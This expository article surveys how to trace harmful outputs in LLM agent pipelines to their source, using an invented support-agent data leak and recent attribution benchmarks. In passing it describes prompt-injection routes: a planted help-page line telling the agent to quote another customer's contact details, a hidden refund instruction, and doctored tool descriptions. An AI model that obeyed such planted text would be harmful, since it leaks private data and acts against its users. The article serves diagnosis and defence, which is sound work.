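# Finding the Source of Unsafe Outputs in Multi-Component AI Agent Pipelines

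## The parts of an agent pipeline and what counts as the source of a harmful output

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model takes actions as well as producing text. It can search documents, query a database or send an email, then use the result to continue its work. An agent usually also includes a document store with a search function, a memory, a set of tools, sometimes other models, and ordinary software that moves text between these parts. The whole arrangement is a *pipeline*, and the ordinary software is its *orchestration code*. When a pipeline produces something harmful, such as an unsafe instruction or another person's private data, the output seldom shows which part was at fault. The fault may come from code that ran a second earlier or from data used to train the model a year before.

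*Failure attribution* means identifying the agent, component or step responsible for a failed run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed automating it because developers were doing it by hand. Their three experts needed about 84 hours to label 184 failures. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, point out that the much older methods for finding faults in conventional software assume traceable executions and largely deterministic parts. The parts of an agent pipeline, however, communicate in natural language, and the same input can yield different outputs.

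### One run, and a leaked phone number

In an invented example, an online shop runs a support agent. Customer A asks when a parcel will arrive, and the agent's reply contains customer B's phone number.

Before A wrote, the shop had *fine-tuned* the model (trained an existing model further) on several years of its own support tickets. This training changed the model's weights, the numerical parameters that stay fixed during a run. The shop had also written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions on tone and policy.

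1. The orchestration code opens a session for A and builds the *context*, which is all the text the model receives for one call. It combines the system prompt, A's message, notes from a memory of earlier conversations, recently used customer data from a cache, and the help pages and old tickets that a *retriever* (a search component) ranks as most relevant.
2. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request to look up A's order. The code executes it, and the order-lookup tool returns a record with a name, an address and a phone number. The code adds the record to the context.
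3. The model, called again, drafts an email.
4. A second agent, which is another model call with its own prompt, checks the draft against shop policy and approves it.
5. The code sends the email.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes a run of this kind as τ = [*s*₀, (*a*₁, *o*₁), …, (*a*ₙ, *o*ₙ), *y*], where *s* is the exact state from which the model acts (instructions, tool descriptions, message history), *a* is an action drawn at random from the model's distribution over possible actions, *o* is what the tool returns, and *y* scores the outcome between 0 and 1. Each state contains the history before it, so a wrong record at step 2 is part of the input at step 3. The sequence has no term for the fine-tuning data or the orchestration code. The data shape the distribution from which every *a* is drawn, and the code assembles every *s*, so a fault in either can affect the whole run.

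B's number could have come from at least five places.

| Candidate source | How the number reached the email | What would have kept it out |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised ticket | The fine-tuning data held a ticket with B's number, and the model reproduced it from its weights | Fine-tuning without that ticket |
| Retrieved ticket | The retriever put an old ticket of B's into the context, and the model copied from it | A search restricted to A's own tickets |
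| Wrong record | The order-lookup tool returned B's record for A's order | The correct record |
| Session cache | The code stored B's details where A's session could read them | A separate cache for each customer |
| Planted instruction | An outsider had added a line to a help page telling the agent to look up another order and quote its contact details | The page without that line |

A sees the same email in all five cases.

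### Origin, activation and symptom

A fault often enters a pipeline some way from where anyone notices it. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) is a test built around that distance. Its simulated pipelines have nine kinds of component (agent, planning, reasoning, retrieval, memory, tool call, guard rail, delegation and model call), and each run has to update one particular record, Record A. At one component, the test generator inserts a reference to Record B. The reference is valid but wrong for this task, so nothing fails at first. Several ordinary steps later, a component resolves the reference to Record B. The update then succeeds on the wrong record, and a final check reports the mismatch.

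Zhu and Pu label five points along such a path: the *origin*, where the fault entered; the *activation*, where a later step first used it; the *first visible deviation*; the *symptom*, here the wrong update; and the *terminal failure*. Suppose the fault in the shop example was in the cache. The origin is the moment the code stored B's details under a key that did not include a customer identifier. The activation is the moment the code read that key while building A's context. The first visible deviation is B's number in that context if the context was logged, and otherwise the draft. The symptom is the outgoing email, and the terminal failure is B's number in a stranger's inbox. In this case the origin is in B's session, perhaps an hour earlier, so the trace of A's run (the recorded sequence of its steps) does not contain it.

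Detecting a failure is a very different task from locating its origin. Given records containing only statuses and basic structure, the models that Zhu and Pu tested could nearly always tell that a run had failed but almost never where the fault began; they mostly named the symptom. In an example from Shah, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund, and the agent looks up the order, decides on a refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The call that issues the refund only carries out a decision made in an earlier step.

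Sometimes it is unclear which of two steps caused a failure. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that failed at step 19 because the answer ignored a requirement that a place be within five minutes' walk. The log is consistent with either the coordinating agent failing to pass the requirement on properly at step 14 or the browsing agent neglecting it at step 16.

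### Cause as a counterfactual

"The number came from the cache" is a causal claim. The usual way to make such a claim precise is with a counterfactual, in this case that the number would not have appeared if the cache had been clean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the popularity of this analysis to the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 work.

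*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) sets out a version that suits engineered systems. It describes a system by its relevant variables, with an equation for how each depends on the others. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. In Halpern's example, a forest fire *FF* depends on lightning *L* and a dropped match *MD*. If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, *FF* = min(*L*, *MD*), and setting *MD* to 0 prevents the fire, so the match was a cause. For the shop, let *C* = 1 if the cache supplied B's details and *Y* = 1 if the email contains B's number. To test whether the cache was a cause, we set *C* to 0, rerun everything downstream, and check whether *Y* falls to 0.

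A factor that passes this test is a *but-for* cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) proves that every but-for cause is also a cause under three more elaborate definitions. A factor may still be a cause if it fails the test, because two sources can each be enough to produce the same output. For example, if B's number was in both the cache and a retrieved ticket, removing only one of them would not change the output.

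Halpern also stresses that a causal verdict is relative to a model. If the model has no variable for smoking, no analysis of it can conclude that smoking caused a cancer. Similarly, an investigator who models the pipeline as only prompts and replies cannot identify the cache as the cause, and will probably blame some other part.

Because language models sample their outputs, the number might have been absent from a second run even if nothing had changed. Shah therefore compares distributions of outcomes and treats as the cause whatever changes the probability of the bad result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that the altered run must actually be executed, because a label assigned by reading a finished transcript cannot separate a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. B's old ticket, for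 example, may well be among the passages retrieved in A's run even though the number came from the wrong order record. They also ask that the altered run differ from the original in exactly the respect the explanation names. Testing whether the wrong record caused the harmful output therefore means swapping in A's correct record, since deleting the record would only test whether the model needed *some* record.

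### Two definitions of the responsible step

Researchers who study failed runs want one step per run as the right answer, and they have defined it in two ways.

Zhang and colleagues look for the *decisive error*. Let *Z*(τ) = 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action at step *t* with a correct one, leave the earlier steps as they were, and call the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The responsible step is

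*t*\* = min { *t* : *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 },

the earliest step whose correction rescues the run. Chen and colleagues look instead for what one might call the *point of no return*:

*t*\* = min { *t* : every feasible continuation after step *t* fails }.

Suppose the order-lookup tool returned B's record at step 2. With the right record, the email would have been fine, so step 2 is the decisive error. But the run is still recoverable after the email is drafted at step 3, because the checking agent can reject the draft. Once it approves the draft at step 4, the code sends the email automatically. Step 4 is therefore the point of no return, and the checker is responsible. Chen and colleagues also hold the verifier responsible in their example, where one agent invents a fact and the verifier fails to catch it two steps later.

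A correction at step 2, 3 or 4 would have prevented the harmful output. The decisive error is step 2, the earliest of these, and the point of no return is step 4, the latest. Shah's rule for re-runs also selects a step late in this range, because it picks the last step at which resampling the action still changes the outcome.

The choice of definition affects how real runs are labeled. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a run from Zhang and colleagues' dataset that was originally labeled as failing at step 3, where a browsing agent could not open the documents it needed. *AgentRx* looks for the first unrecoverable failure, and it chose step 33. The coordinating agent had worked around the access problem by handing the job to a file-reading agent, which then tried to open a file that did not exist. The paper treats the original label as a misdiagnosis, but that label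 may be right. If the browser had opened the documents at step 3, the file-reading agent might never have been needed, which would make step 3 the decisive error. Both labels come from people reading the log, so the question remains open.

Both definitions have problems when read literally. Zhang and colleagues let the actions after the corrected step be "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", and if everything afterwards goes right, the first mistake in a run will nearly always qualify, however trivial. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) and *ReCast* (2026) avoid this by having the system itself continue from the corrected step. The problem with the point of no return is that a model that samples its words could always leave the number out by chance, so strictly nothing is inevitable until the email has been sent. Chen and colleagues avoid this by asking whose job it was to catch the error,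 which is sensible but adds a judgement about duties to a definition that looked purely causal.

Both schemes leave a larger gap for cases like the shop's. *ReCast* admits only model actions as candidates, which excludes the order-lookup tool and the cache. Chen and colleagues also include functional parts such as planning and tool use. A memorised ticket fits neither scheme, because the fault entered before step 1. At best, either scheme can identify the step at which the model wrote the number.

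### Blame and repair

Finding the cause does not settle who deserves blame. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) draws on the psychology of such judgements, in which causal involvement does not by itself establish responsibility, and responsibility does not establish blame. Halpern gives the example of a doctor whose treatment kills a patient through a side effect the doctor did not know about. The treatment caused the death, but the doctor may not be to blame, unless the doctor ought to have known. In another example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and none of the ten knows whose. Only the marksman with that rifle causes the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. The engineers who fine-tuned the shop's model on raw tickets are in the doctor's position, and a trace cannot show how much they should have known about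 memorisation.

The best place to repair a failure is a separate question from where it began. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), which tests models on diagnosing failures in a simulated retailer's back office, describes an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy at step 5 fixes the failure, and so does correcting the amount at step 40. Canale and Soulis count both repairs as valid and say that this measures where an intervention works, which need not be where the failure began. In the shop example, a filter that compares every phone number in an outgoing email with the recipient's own record would stop all five versions of the leak, but the cache or the memorised ticket would remain and could leak through another channel.

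### Levels of access

Which of these questions an investigator can answer depends on what the investigator can see.

- **Text only**, or *black-box access*: sending inputs and reading the replies. Customer A is in this position.
- **Token probabilities**: the model's numerical probability for each word or word fragment (*token*). An unusually high probability for B's exact digits, with nothing in the context to prompt them, would hint at memorisation.
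- **Full logs**: every prompt as the model received it, along with tool arguments, tool results and session identifiers. Many logs keep only outputs. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the 184 failures in Zhang and colleagues' dataset, developers could not reliably find the cause from such a log.
- **Weights**: the model's parameters, which allow an investigator to compute how internal quantities respond to a change.
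- **Training data**: the tickets themselves, in which one can simply search for the number.

Having a higher level of access does not guarantee having the lower ones. A shop that rents its model from a vendor may have complete logs and the fine-tuning tickets but no weights, while the vendor has the weights but none of the shop's tool logs. Rerunning the pipeline requires a further kind of access, which a saved log does not provide. With too little access, it may be impossible to identify the source. Zhu and Pu constructed pairs of runs that have different origins but identical visible records, and the only correct response for those pairs is that the evidence is insufficient.

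### Measures of accuracy

For methods that identify the source of a failure, *agent accuracy* (or component accuracy) is the share of failed runs in which the method names the right component, and *step accuracy* is the share in which it names the exact step. Zhu and Pu score an invalid answer or an abstention as wrong. Some authors allow a tolerance, counting an answer within, say, three steps of the true one as correct. Both figures need to be compared with random guessing, which finds the right step 2% of the time in a 50-step run and the right component 11% of the time when there are nine equally likely components.

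They also depend on human labels, which people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues' annotators were unsure of 15 to 30% of their labels. Chen and colleagues' annotators initially reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the responsible step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a dataset that keeps the annotators' differing views instead of reducing them to one answer. That seems more honest when two definitions of the responsible step are in use.

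Other methods return a ranking or a score. *Precision at k* is the share of the top *k* items that are correct. For example, if a method ranks the fine-tuning tickets by their influence on the leaked number, and three of its top five contributed, precision at 5 is 0.6. The measure does not count contributing tickets ranked lower.

A yes-or-no test, such as whether a given phone number was in the training data, has a *true positive rate*, the share of true cases it flags, and a *false positive rate*, the share of false cases it flags. Lowering the score needed for a yes raises both rates. *AUC* (area under the curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random true case scores above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

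A test with a respectable AUC can still be useless for deciding whether a particular number was in the training data. Say the shop has 10,000 customers, and the numbers of 100 of them were in the fine-tuning tickets. A test with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 60 of those 100, and also 495 of the other 9,900, so only about one in nine flagged numbers was in the tickets. To establish that B's number in particular came from training, the relevant measure is the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

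## Reading the execution log for the faulty step

An engineer at the shop will probably start by reading the trace of customer A's run. That works for a run of five steps, but longer logs are slow to read. *AgentRx* (Barke et al.) reports that its annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes on a typical failed run. Researchers have therefore used a language model, which they call a *judge*, to read the logs instead. The judge receives the log of a failed run and names the component and step that it identifies as the source of the failure. This is the easiest method for anyone who already has logs, because it doesn't require model weights, training data or a way to rerun the pipeline.

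### Three ways to present a log

Zhang and colleagues tested three procedures. In the *all-at-once* procedure, the judge gets the task and the whole log in a single prompt and names an agent and a step. In the *step-by-step* procedure, it sees the log one step at a time and decides after each whether a mistake has just occurred, stopping at the first yes. In *binary search*, the judge sees the full log, decides whether the mistake is in the upper or lower half, and repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains. For a 50-step log, all-at-once takes one call, step-by-step takes up to 50, and binary search takes about six.

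A judge given a long log in one prompt may overlook a detail in the middle. A judge that reads the log from the start stops at the first step that looks wrong, even if the agent fixed the problem two steps later. In binary search, a wrong first choice discards the half of the log that contains the fault.

Suppose the shop's order-lookup tool returned B's record. A step-by-step judge that compares the name on the record with the customer's name correctly stops at step 2. If the cache was at fault instead and the log includes the context, the same judge stops at step 1, where B's details first appear, even though the error originated in B's session.

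Zhang and colleagues tested the three procedures on Who&When, their dataset, which has become the standard test. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. A program assembled 126 of these systems, and the other is Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents that browse the web, read files and write code. The tasks are factual questions that take several steps to answer. In 2025, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the faulty step. Some methods did worse than random guessing. On Magentic-One's logs, which are much longer, the best method found the faulty step 8.77% of the time. The reasoning models of that period, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, were also not accurate enough to be useful.

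These figures average over two conditions, one in which the judge had the correct answer to the task and one in which it did not. The shop's engineer is in the first, easier condition, since anyone can see that B's number does not belong in the email.

### Deriving checks before judging

A judge reading a raw log has to notice when one line contradicts another from twenty steps earlier. *AgentRx* separates this work from the judging. It first converts the log to a common format. A model then writes *constraints*, which are conditions that a correct run should satisfy. The model derives global constraints once, from the tool descriptions and any written policy, and derives dynamic constraints at each step from the task and the steps so far.

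A constraint *C* has two parts. The guard *G* determines whether the constraint applies at step *k*, for example because that step calls a certain tool. The assertion Φ then either holds or fails. Ordinary code checks assertions about structured fields, such as whether two values are equal, and a language model checks those that only make sense in natural language. Each failure goes into a validation log,

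*V* = { (*k*, *C*, *e*) : *G* applies at step *k* and Φ fails there },

where *e* is the evidence. In one of Barke and colleagues' examples, a shopping assistant tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. The constraint recounts the options in the tool's response, and the violation is stored with the lines that contradict the assistant.

Finally, a judge reads the run, the validation log and a checklist of nine failure categories, and picks the first step whose violation is enough to explain the failure. It may disregard the violations if the rest of the run suggests that a different step caused the failure.

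For the shop, a useful constraint would require every order record the agent reads to carry the customer identifier of the current session. The wrong-record fault violates this constraint at step 2, but a memorised ticket never does, because the tool did return A's record. If the phone-number filter described earlier were written as a constraint, it would fail at step 3 whichever source was at fault, so it would not show where the digits came from.

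Barke and colleagues tested this on 170 failed runs, using GPT-5 as the judge. On customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, giving the judge the constraint violations raised its step accuracy from 29.9% to 42.7%. On Magentic-One runs, accuracy rose from 32.6% to 36.4% in the best configuration. On an incident-response system whose runs have a median length of three steps, the judge alone already scored 80.2%, so there was little left to gain. A diagnosis cost about $0.18, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone, and most of the difference came from writing the constraints.

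The violations can also mislead the judge. In one run, the coordinating agent wrongly assumed that a PDF had been downloaded and based its plan on that. The validation log recorded a real violation much later, at step 51, when a content filter blocked the run. The judge attributed the failure to the filter, although the block resulted from the earlier assumption.

### Results in late 2026

Several newer methods try to separate the step that caused a failure from the steps that only show its effects by reconstructing how information moved through the run. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model draw a graph in which each edge records what a later step took from an earlier one. The model lists every step that might violate the task's requirements and traces each one back to its sources and forward to its effects. In a final call, the model judges whether a correct action was possible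 at each plausible cause and would have prevented the failure.

In one Who&When run, a browsing agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, an assistant compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives a count of five shared films instead of the correct six. The graph links step 12 to step 16 and step 16 to step 19. Comparing steps 12 and 16 shows that the missing film was in the table but the assistant left it out. The method identifies step 16 as the faulty step, as the human annotators did.

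Deng and colleagues ran older methods on the same 184 runs with the same models. With GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, as the judge, the share of runs in which each method found the step was:

| Method | Exact step | Within 1 step | Within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| *AgentRx* | 38.6% | 51.6% | 67.9% |
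| *DeFA* | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

*DeFA* named the right agent in 72.3% of runs. The best step accuracy on this dataset has more than tripled since 2025. A single prompt with the whole log picks the exact step less than a fifth of the time, but it lands within one step of the label nearly half the time and within three steps about as often as *DeFA*. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, the single prompt does slightly better than *DeFA* at the three-step tolerance. The graph therefore adds little for an engineer who will read the log around the suggested step, but it helps an automatic repair tool that edits exactly one step a lot.

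*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, October 2026) presents another method that traces errors along the flow of information. It adds a separate search for loops, in which agents keep repeating an unsuccessful action and no single step looks decisive. It improved on the previous best step accuracy by 3.45 points on the hand-built system's runs and 4.40 points on the others. Both methods have a model judge by reading whether a corrected step would have rescued the run, without executing the corrected run.

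Better models account for part of the progress. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked several commercial models to identify the faulty step. GPT-5.6 Terra found it in 52.4% of runs from the automatically assembled systems, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of runs from the hand-built system. Every score on the hand-built system is a multiple of 1/28, which suggests a test set of about 28 runs, so a single run changes a score by about 3.6 points.

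Finding the faulty step remains hard in much longer logs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 runs that failed without any deliberately inserted error. The mean length is 156 steps, and in the median run 48 steps follow the original error. In one run, a travel-planning agent records a hotel's nightly price as the price of two nights. Later checks correct an unrelated mistake in the food budget but leave the hotel total unchanged.

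With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the all-at-once procedure found the exact step in 7.6% of these runs, and the best method found it in 24.1%. The best method retrieves suspicious steps, then checks whether the error was already in the instructions that the agent at each of those steps had received. It named the right role 51.1% of the time, compared with 40.3% for always guessing the most common role for each type of task. The five older methods in the comparison scored 30.4% to 36.4% on Who&When with the same model, but 2.8% to 13.2% on these runs. The tasks differ as well as the lengths, so length may not fully explain the lower scores.

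### What a log has to contain

A judge can find only what the log contains. Chen and colleagues measured this with TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. For each step, they recorded which component acted, the complete input it received, its output, and the raw exchange with any tool. They also kept the prompts, tool lists and design of the whole system. They captured all this without changing the agents, by placing a small program between the agent system and the model provider to copy every request and response. The shop could do the same, and would then have the exact context that its model received.

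Chen and colleagues then hid parts of the record from a judge that could search the log for what it needed. With everything visible, it found the responsible step 30% of the time. Without the inputs the figure was 19%, without the system-level information 23%, and without either 17%. The paper's headline of a 76% improvement is the relative gain from 17% to 30%. Naming the responsible component suffered less, falling from 66% to 54%. (Letting the judge re-run the system from suspected steps added about three points to step accuracy.)

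In a case like the shop's, a log that records outputs but not inputs shows the order-lookup tool returning A's correct record, then a draft containing B's number. A memorised ticket, a retrieved ticket and a faulty cache would all produce this same log, so investigators can't tell from it which one caused the error.

*TelemetrySuffBench* examines which log fields contain the evidence needed to locate a fault. Zhu and Pu took 312 simulated runs, 216 of them with a planted fault, and gave five models several versions of each run's record. With the full record, the models located the fault's origin between 33.8% of the time (Qwen 3.7 Max) and 97.2% of the time (GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5). Three reduced versions kept fields such as event types, tool names, statuses and the links between steps. Two of these followed OpenTelemetry and OpenInference, common standards for recording what software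 and AI applications do. On all three, the models detected failures with an F1 score (which combines missed failures and false alarms) of 99.5% to 100% but found the origin at most 0.5% of the time. Zhu and Pu kept only the generic fields, and both standards can record more, so a team that uses either one should check what its own configuration stores before relying on the logs.

They next removed one kind of information at a time on a subset with 144 faults. "Provenance" here means the records showing which real object a reference pointed to and where it came from.

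| What the log contained | Origin found (range over five models) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 40.3–100% |
| Everything except the content of decisions | 0% |
| Everything except provenance | 9.0–66.0% |
| Everything except tool inputs and state changes | 81.2–100% |
| Only identities, decisions, provenance and the final check's findings | 86.1–100% |
| The same without identities | 5.6–61.8% |
| Only tool and state data, the final check's findings and final status | 0% |

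A log therefore needs to show what was decided, who decided it, and what the decision referred to. More detail about later events does not make up for missing any of this, and it can make the faulty step harder to find. Four of the five models did as well or better without the tool and state data, perhaps because that data draws attention to the later steps where the damage is easiest to see.

The table's results depend on how Zhu and Pu built the runs. The fault they planted is a wrong decision, so removing the decisions also removes the fault. The very high scores also come from simulated runs. On the TraceElephant logs, where the failures arose naturally, the same five models found the labelled step between 9.6% and 24.3% of the time with full content and never without it. The finding that content is essential therefore carries over to real systems, but the 97% score does not.

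### When the log cannot settle it

Zhu and Pu use pairs of indistinguishable runs to test whether a judge recognises such a case. The two runs in a pair share the task, the wrong reference and the final error, but the fault enters at a different component in each. Hiding the fields that distinguish the runs makes their logs byte-for-byte identical. A judge that names an origin from such a log will be wrong about at least one run in the pair, and any correct answer will be luck.

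Zhu and Pu instructed the models to abstain when the evidence did not identify a single origin. When the ambiguous log was also sparse, every model abstained. When it was rich in other details, Claude Opus 5 still named a single origin in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max every time. The risk for an investigator is therefore a long, detailed log that lacks the field needed to identify the origin.

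Instructing the models instead to rule out the alternative origins before answering reduced the unsupported answers to 0%, 13.9% and 38.9% for the first three models, but had no effect on the other two. It also increased how often GPT-5.6 Sol abstained when the log did contain the answer, from 24.3% to 34.0% of those cases.

The shop's engineer can apply the same test without a benchmark. Before accepting a judge's verdict that the cache was at fault, the engineer can ask whether the log would look the same if the number had come from a retrieved ticket instead. If so, the verdict is a guess, because the log doesn't distinguish between the two sources.

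### Whether the scores measure diagnosis

A high score on these benchmarks is supposed to mean that the judge compared the faulty step with the rest of the run. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested whether a simpler method could also score well. One of the benchmarks they audited was Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When that is labeled by inserting an error at a known step. They trained a basic word classifier to score each step using only the words in that step, then took the highest-scoring step in each run as its answer.

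Two systems in that benchmark record the agent's reasoning. Using that text, the classifier found the faulty step in 100% of 311 runs from one system and 95.2% of 3,276 runs from the other. GPT-4.1, given the whole log, found it in 58.8% of the smaller set. The classifier gave its largest weights to words such as "already", "so" and "now". The inserted errors may be blatant enough for a careful reader to recognise from the one step, or inserting them may leave traces in the wording. Xu and Gao's tests cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a method can get a top score on these runs without comparing steps.

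The smaller set also reveals the faulty step in another way. The procedure that inserts the error leaves the later steps without any reasoning text, so the last step with reasoning is the faulty one in 310 of 311 runs. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small open models on the benchmark's labels, and these scored 99.7% to 100%. They then filled the empty fields after the error with plausible reasoning about the task, leaving the error itself where it was. The fine-tuned judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while the scores of judges without this training (*zero-shot* judges) fell by at most 9.

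So a judge fine-tuned on inserted errors can score almost perfectly and still be useless on the shop's logs. Xu and Gao did not audit *DeFA*, but their result is a reason for caution about its 80.3% step accuracy on 300 runs from Who&When Pro, where even the single-prompt judge scored 69.7%. Runs in that benchmark are also short, averaging under eight steps. *DeFA*'s 52.7% on Who&When, where the failures arose naturally, is a better guide to what the method can do.

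Zero-shot judges look better on natural failures. Xu and Gao also examined AFTraj, which mixes 108 inserted errors with 55 natural failures. The word classifier and GPT-4.1 tied at 50.3% on the full set. The classifier led 65.7% to 48.1% on the inserted errors, but GPT-4.1 led 54.5% to 20.0% on the natural failures, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scored 54.5%. The judges must therefore be using more than the wording of one step.

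The sample is small. The kind of task may also explain part of the difference, because the inserted errors come largely from coding and mathematics tasks, while most of the natural ones come from tool-using agents. Natural labels have regularities too, since a classifier that saw only each turn's role, position, length and formatting picked the correct turn in 63.1% of a separate set of 320 natural failures.

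The choice of score can also hide large differences between methods. On Aegis, a benchmark in which several agents may be at fault, GPT-4.1 scores 50.0% on a measure that gives partial credit, while a rule that blames every agent scores 49.2%. When only exactly correct sets of agents count, GPT-4.1 scores 20.7% and the rule scores 1.5%.

### Disagreement among annotators

People label the faulty step in natural failures, and they often disagree. In *LongRCA Bench*, pairs of annotators who independently read the same run named the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, their steps were more than 20 apart. Two experts then settled the disputed cases, so the final labels are better than these figures suggest, but the low agreement makes a judge's 24.1% look less poor.

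*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that earlier judges scored poorly mostly because the labels allowed only one answer. Its three experts marked every step they considered at fault in 289 runs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. In the paper's example, one analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first, and another finds it acceptable to start by writing code. When models answered several times, the range of steps they chose matched the experts' range well.

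This criticism is fair when the dispute is about what the agents should have done. It applies less to the shop, because whether B's number came from the cache is a question of fact, even though engineers may disagree about whether the lookup or the checker failed worse.

### Information inside the judge

Zheng and colleagues examined another possible explanation for the low scores, that a judge's internal state contains the answer but its reply fails to express it. They recorded the internal activations of seven small open models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) at the end of each step of a log. They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, to pick out the labelled step. For the largest model, Qwen 7B, the probe found the step in 47.6% of the runs from automatically assembled systems, compared with 14.3% for the best of three prompting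 methods.

They then tried to use this information. Some of a model's attention heads (the parts that move information between positions in the text) concentrate on the faulty step, and others have the most influence on the step number the model outputs. Feeding the first group's signal about which step is faulty into the second group raised Qwen 7B's step accuracy to 30.2%.

The probe learned from the benchmark's own labels, so it could have scored well by picking up regularities of the kind that Xu and Gao found. Its high score therefore does not prove that the model had worked out the cause. The gap may also be limited to small models, since the best commercial models outscored every probe in the study when asked directly. The technique also requires access to the judge's weights, though not to those of the failed pipeline.

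### Locating unsafe behaviour

Nearly all of these benchmarks concern wrong answers and unfinished tasks. A leak can happen even when the task succeeds. For example, A may well have learned when the parcel would arrive. Two benchmarks test whether judges can locate the source of harm.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies runs in which an agent does something dangerous without being attacked, such as sending private notes to the wrong contact because it skipped a check on the recipient. The benchmark has 596 runs, most of them synthetic, averaging 24 steps. A judge has to say whether a run is unsafe, mark the risky steps, and name the type of failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.3 out of 100 on detecting unsafe runs and 59.4 on marking the risky steps, where an answer within three steps of the label counted as correct. When it also had to name the type of failure, it scored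 45.9 with five broad types and 36.1 with twelve narrower ones. Trained human evaluators scored 91.0, 89.6, 81.6 and 73.2 on the same four measures.

The tolerance is generous, because a single guess covers seven steps of a 24-step run. The people's scores still show that the logs contain the information needed to locate the fault. Giving the models more reasoning time made little difference. Xu and Gao's concern also applies here, because a model created the unsafe synthetic runs by inserting one to three faults into safe ones.

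*HINTBench* labels the step at which the agent misbehaves. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has no step labels. It gives each of its 497 unsafe runs one of eight labels for the source of the danger, meaning the earliest factor that introduced it. These sources include a malicious user, an instruction hidden in a web page or document, a corrupted tool result, and a failure of the model itself. GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 76.7% on telling unsafe runs from safe ones but named the right source in 33.6% of the unsafe ones. A small model trained on agent runs named the right source more often, in 46.8%.

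The average covers large differences between sources. GPT-5.4 identified malicious users 73.8% of the time. The small trained model identified tools that were themselves malicious 24.0% of the time, and the other three models that Li and colleagues compared in detail, including GPT-5.4, scored close to zero. In one run, the danger came from a doctored tool description. All four models recognised the run as unsafe, but most blamed something more familiar, such as the user's request or unreliable information.

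That weakness is a problem for the shop because two of the five candidate sources, the wrong record and the planted instruction, reach the model through a tool or a document. The session cache is an even bigger problem because none of ATBench's eight labels covers a fault in the orchestration code. A judge choosing among those labels would have to attribute the fault to something else.

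## Re-running the pipeline with one thing changed

An engineer who suspects the order-lookup tool can restore customer A's run to the moment before the tool returned a record, replace B's record with A's correct one, and let the pipeline continue. If B's number no longer appears, the wrong record was a cause. Researchers use the term *replay* for restoring a run at a chosen step and executing it again, with or without a change. Replay lets the engineer observe the effect of a change, which a judge reading a log can only predict.

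Counting patterns across finished runs is no substitute for the experiment, because the patterns can reflect how the test cases were built. Pakhomov and Nijkamp illustrate this with ActBench, a collection of runs that test whether hostile content can make agents act unsafely. Among the successful attacks they could classify, 84.9% reached the agent through a service's response, and the rest through local files, memory or tool descriptions. That share is close to the 84.6% of test cases that delivered the hostile content through a service's response. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show a difference in vulnerability between the routes.

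### Five ways to change a run

Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, treats a run as a causal model of the kind Halpern describes, whose variables are the run's states, actions and tool results. After an intervention on one variable, the tool keeps everything before it as recorded and has the agent decide everything after it again. The tool offers five interventions.

| Intervention | What changes | Example from the shop |
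|---|---|---|
| Redraw an action | The same model chooses again from the same state | The model writes the email again |
| Force an action | The investigator dictates the choice | The checking agent rejects the draft |
| Replace an observation | The tool's result | The lookup returns A's correct record |
| Edit the context | The text the model has seen so far | The help page no longer has the planted line |
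| Swap the model | The model, from that step onward | The original model replaces the fine-tuned one |

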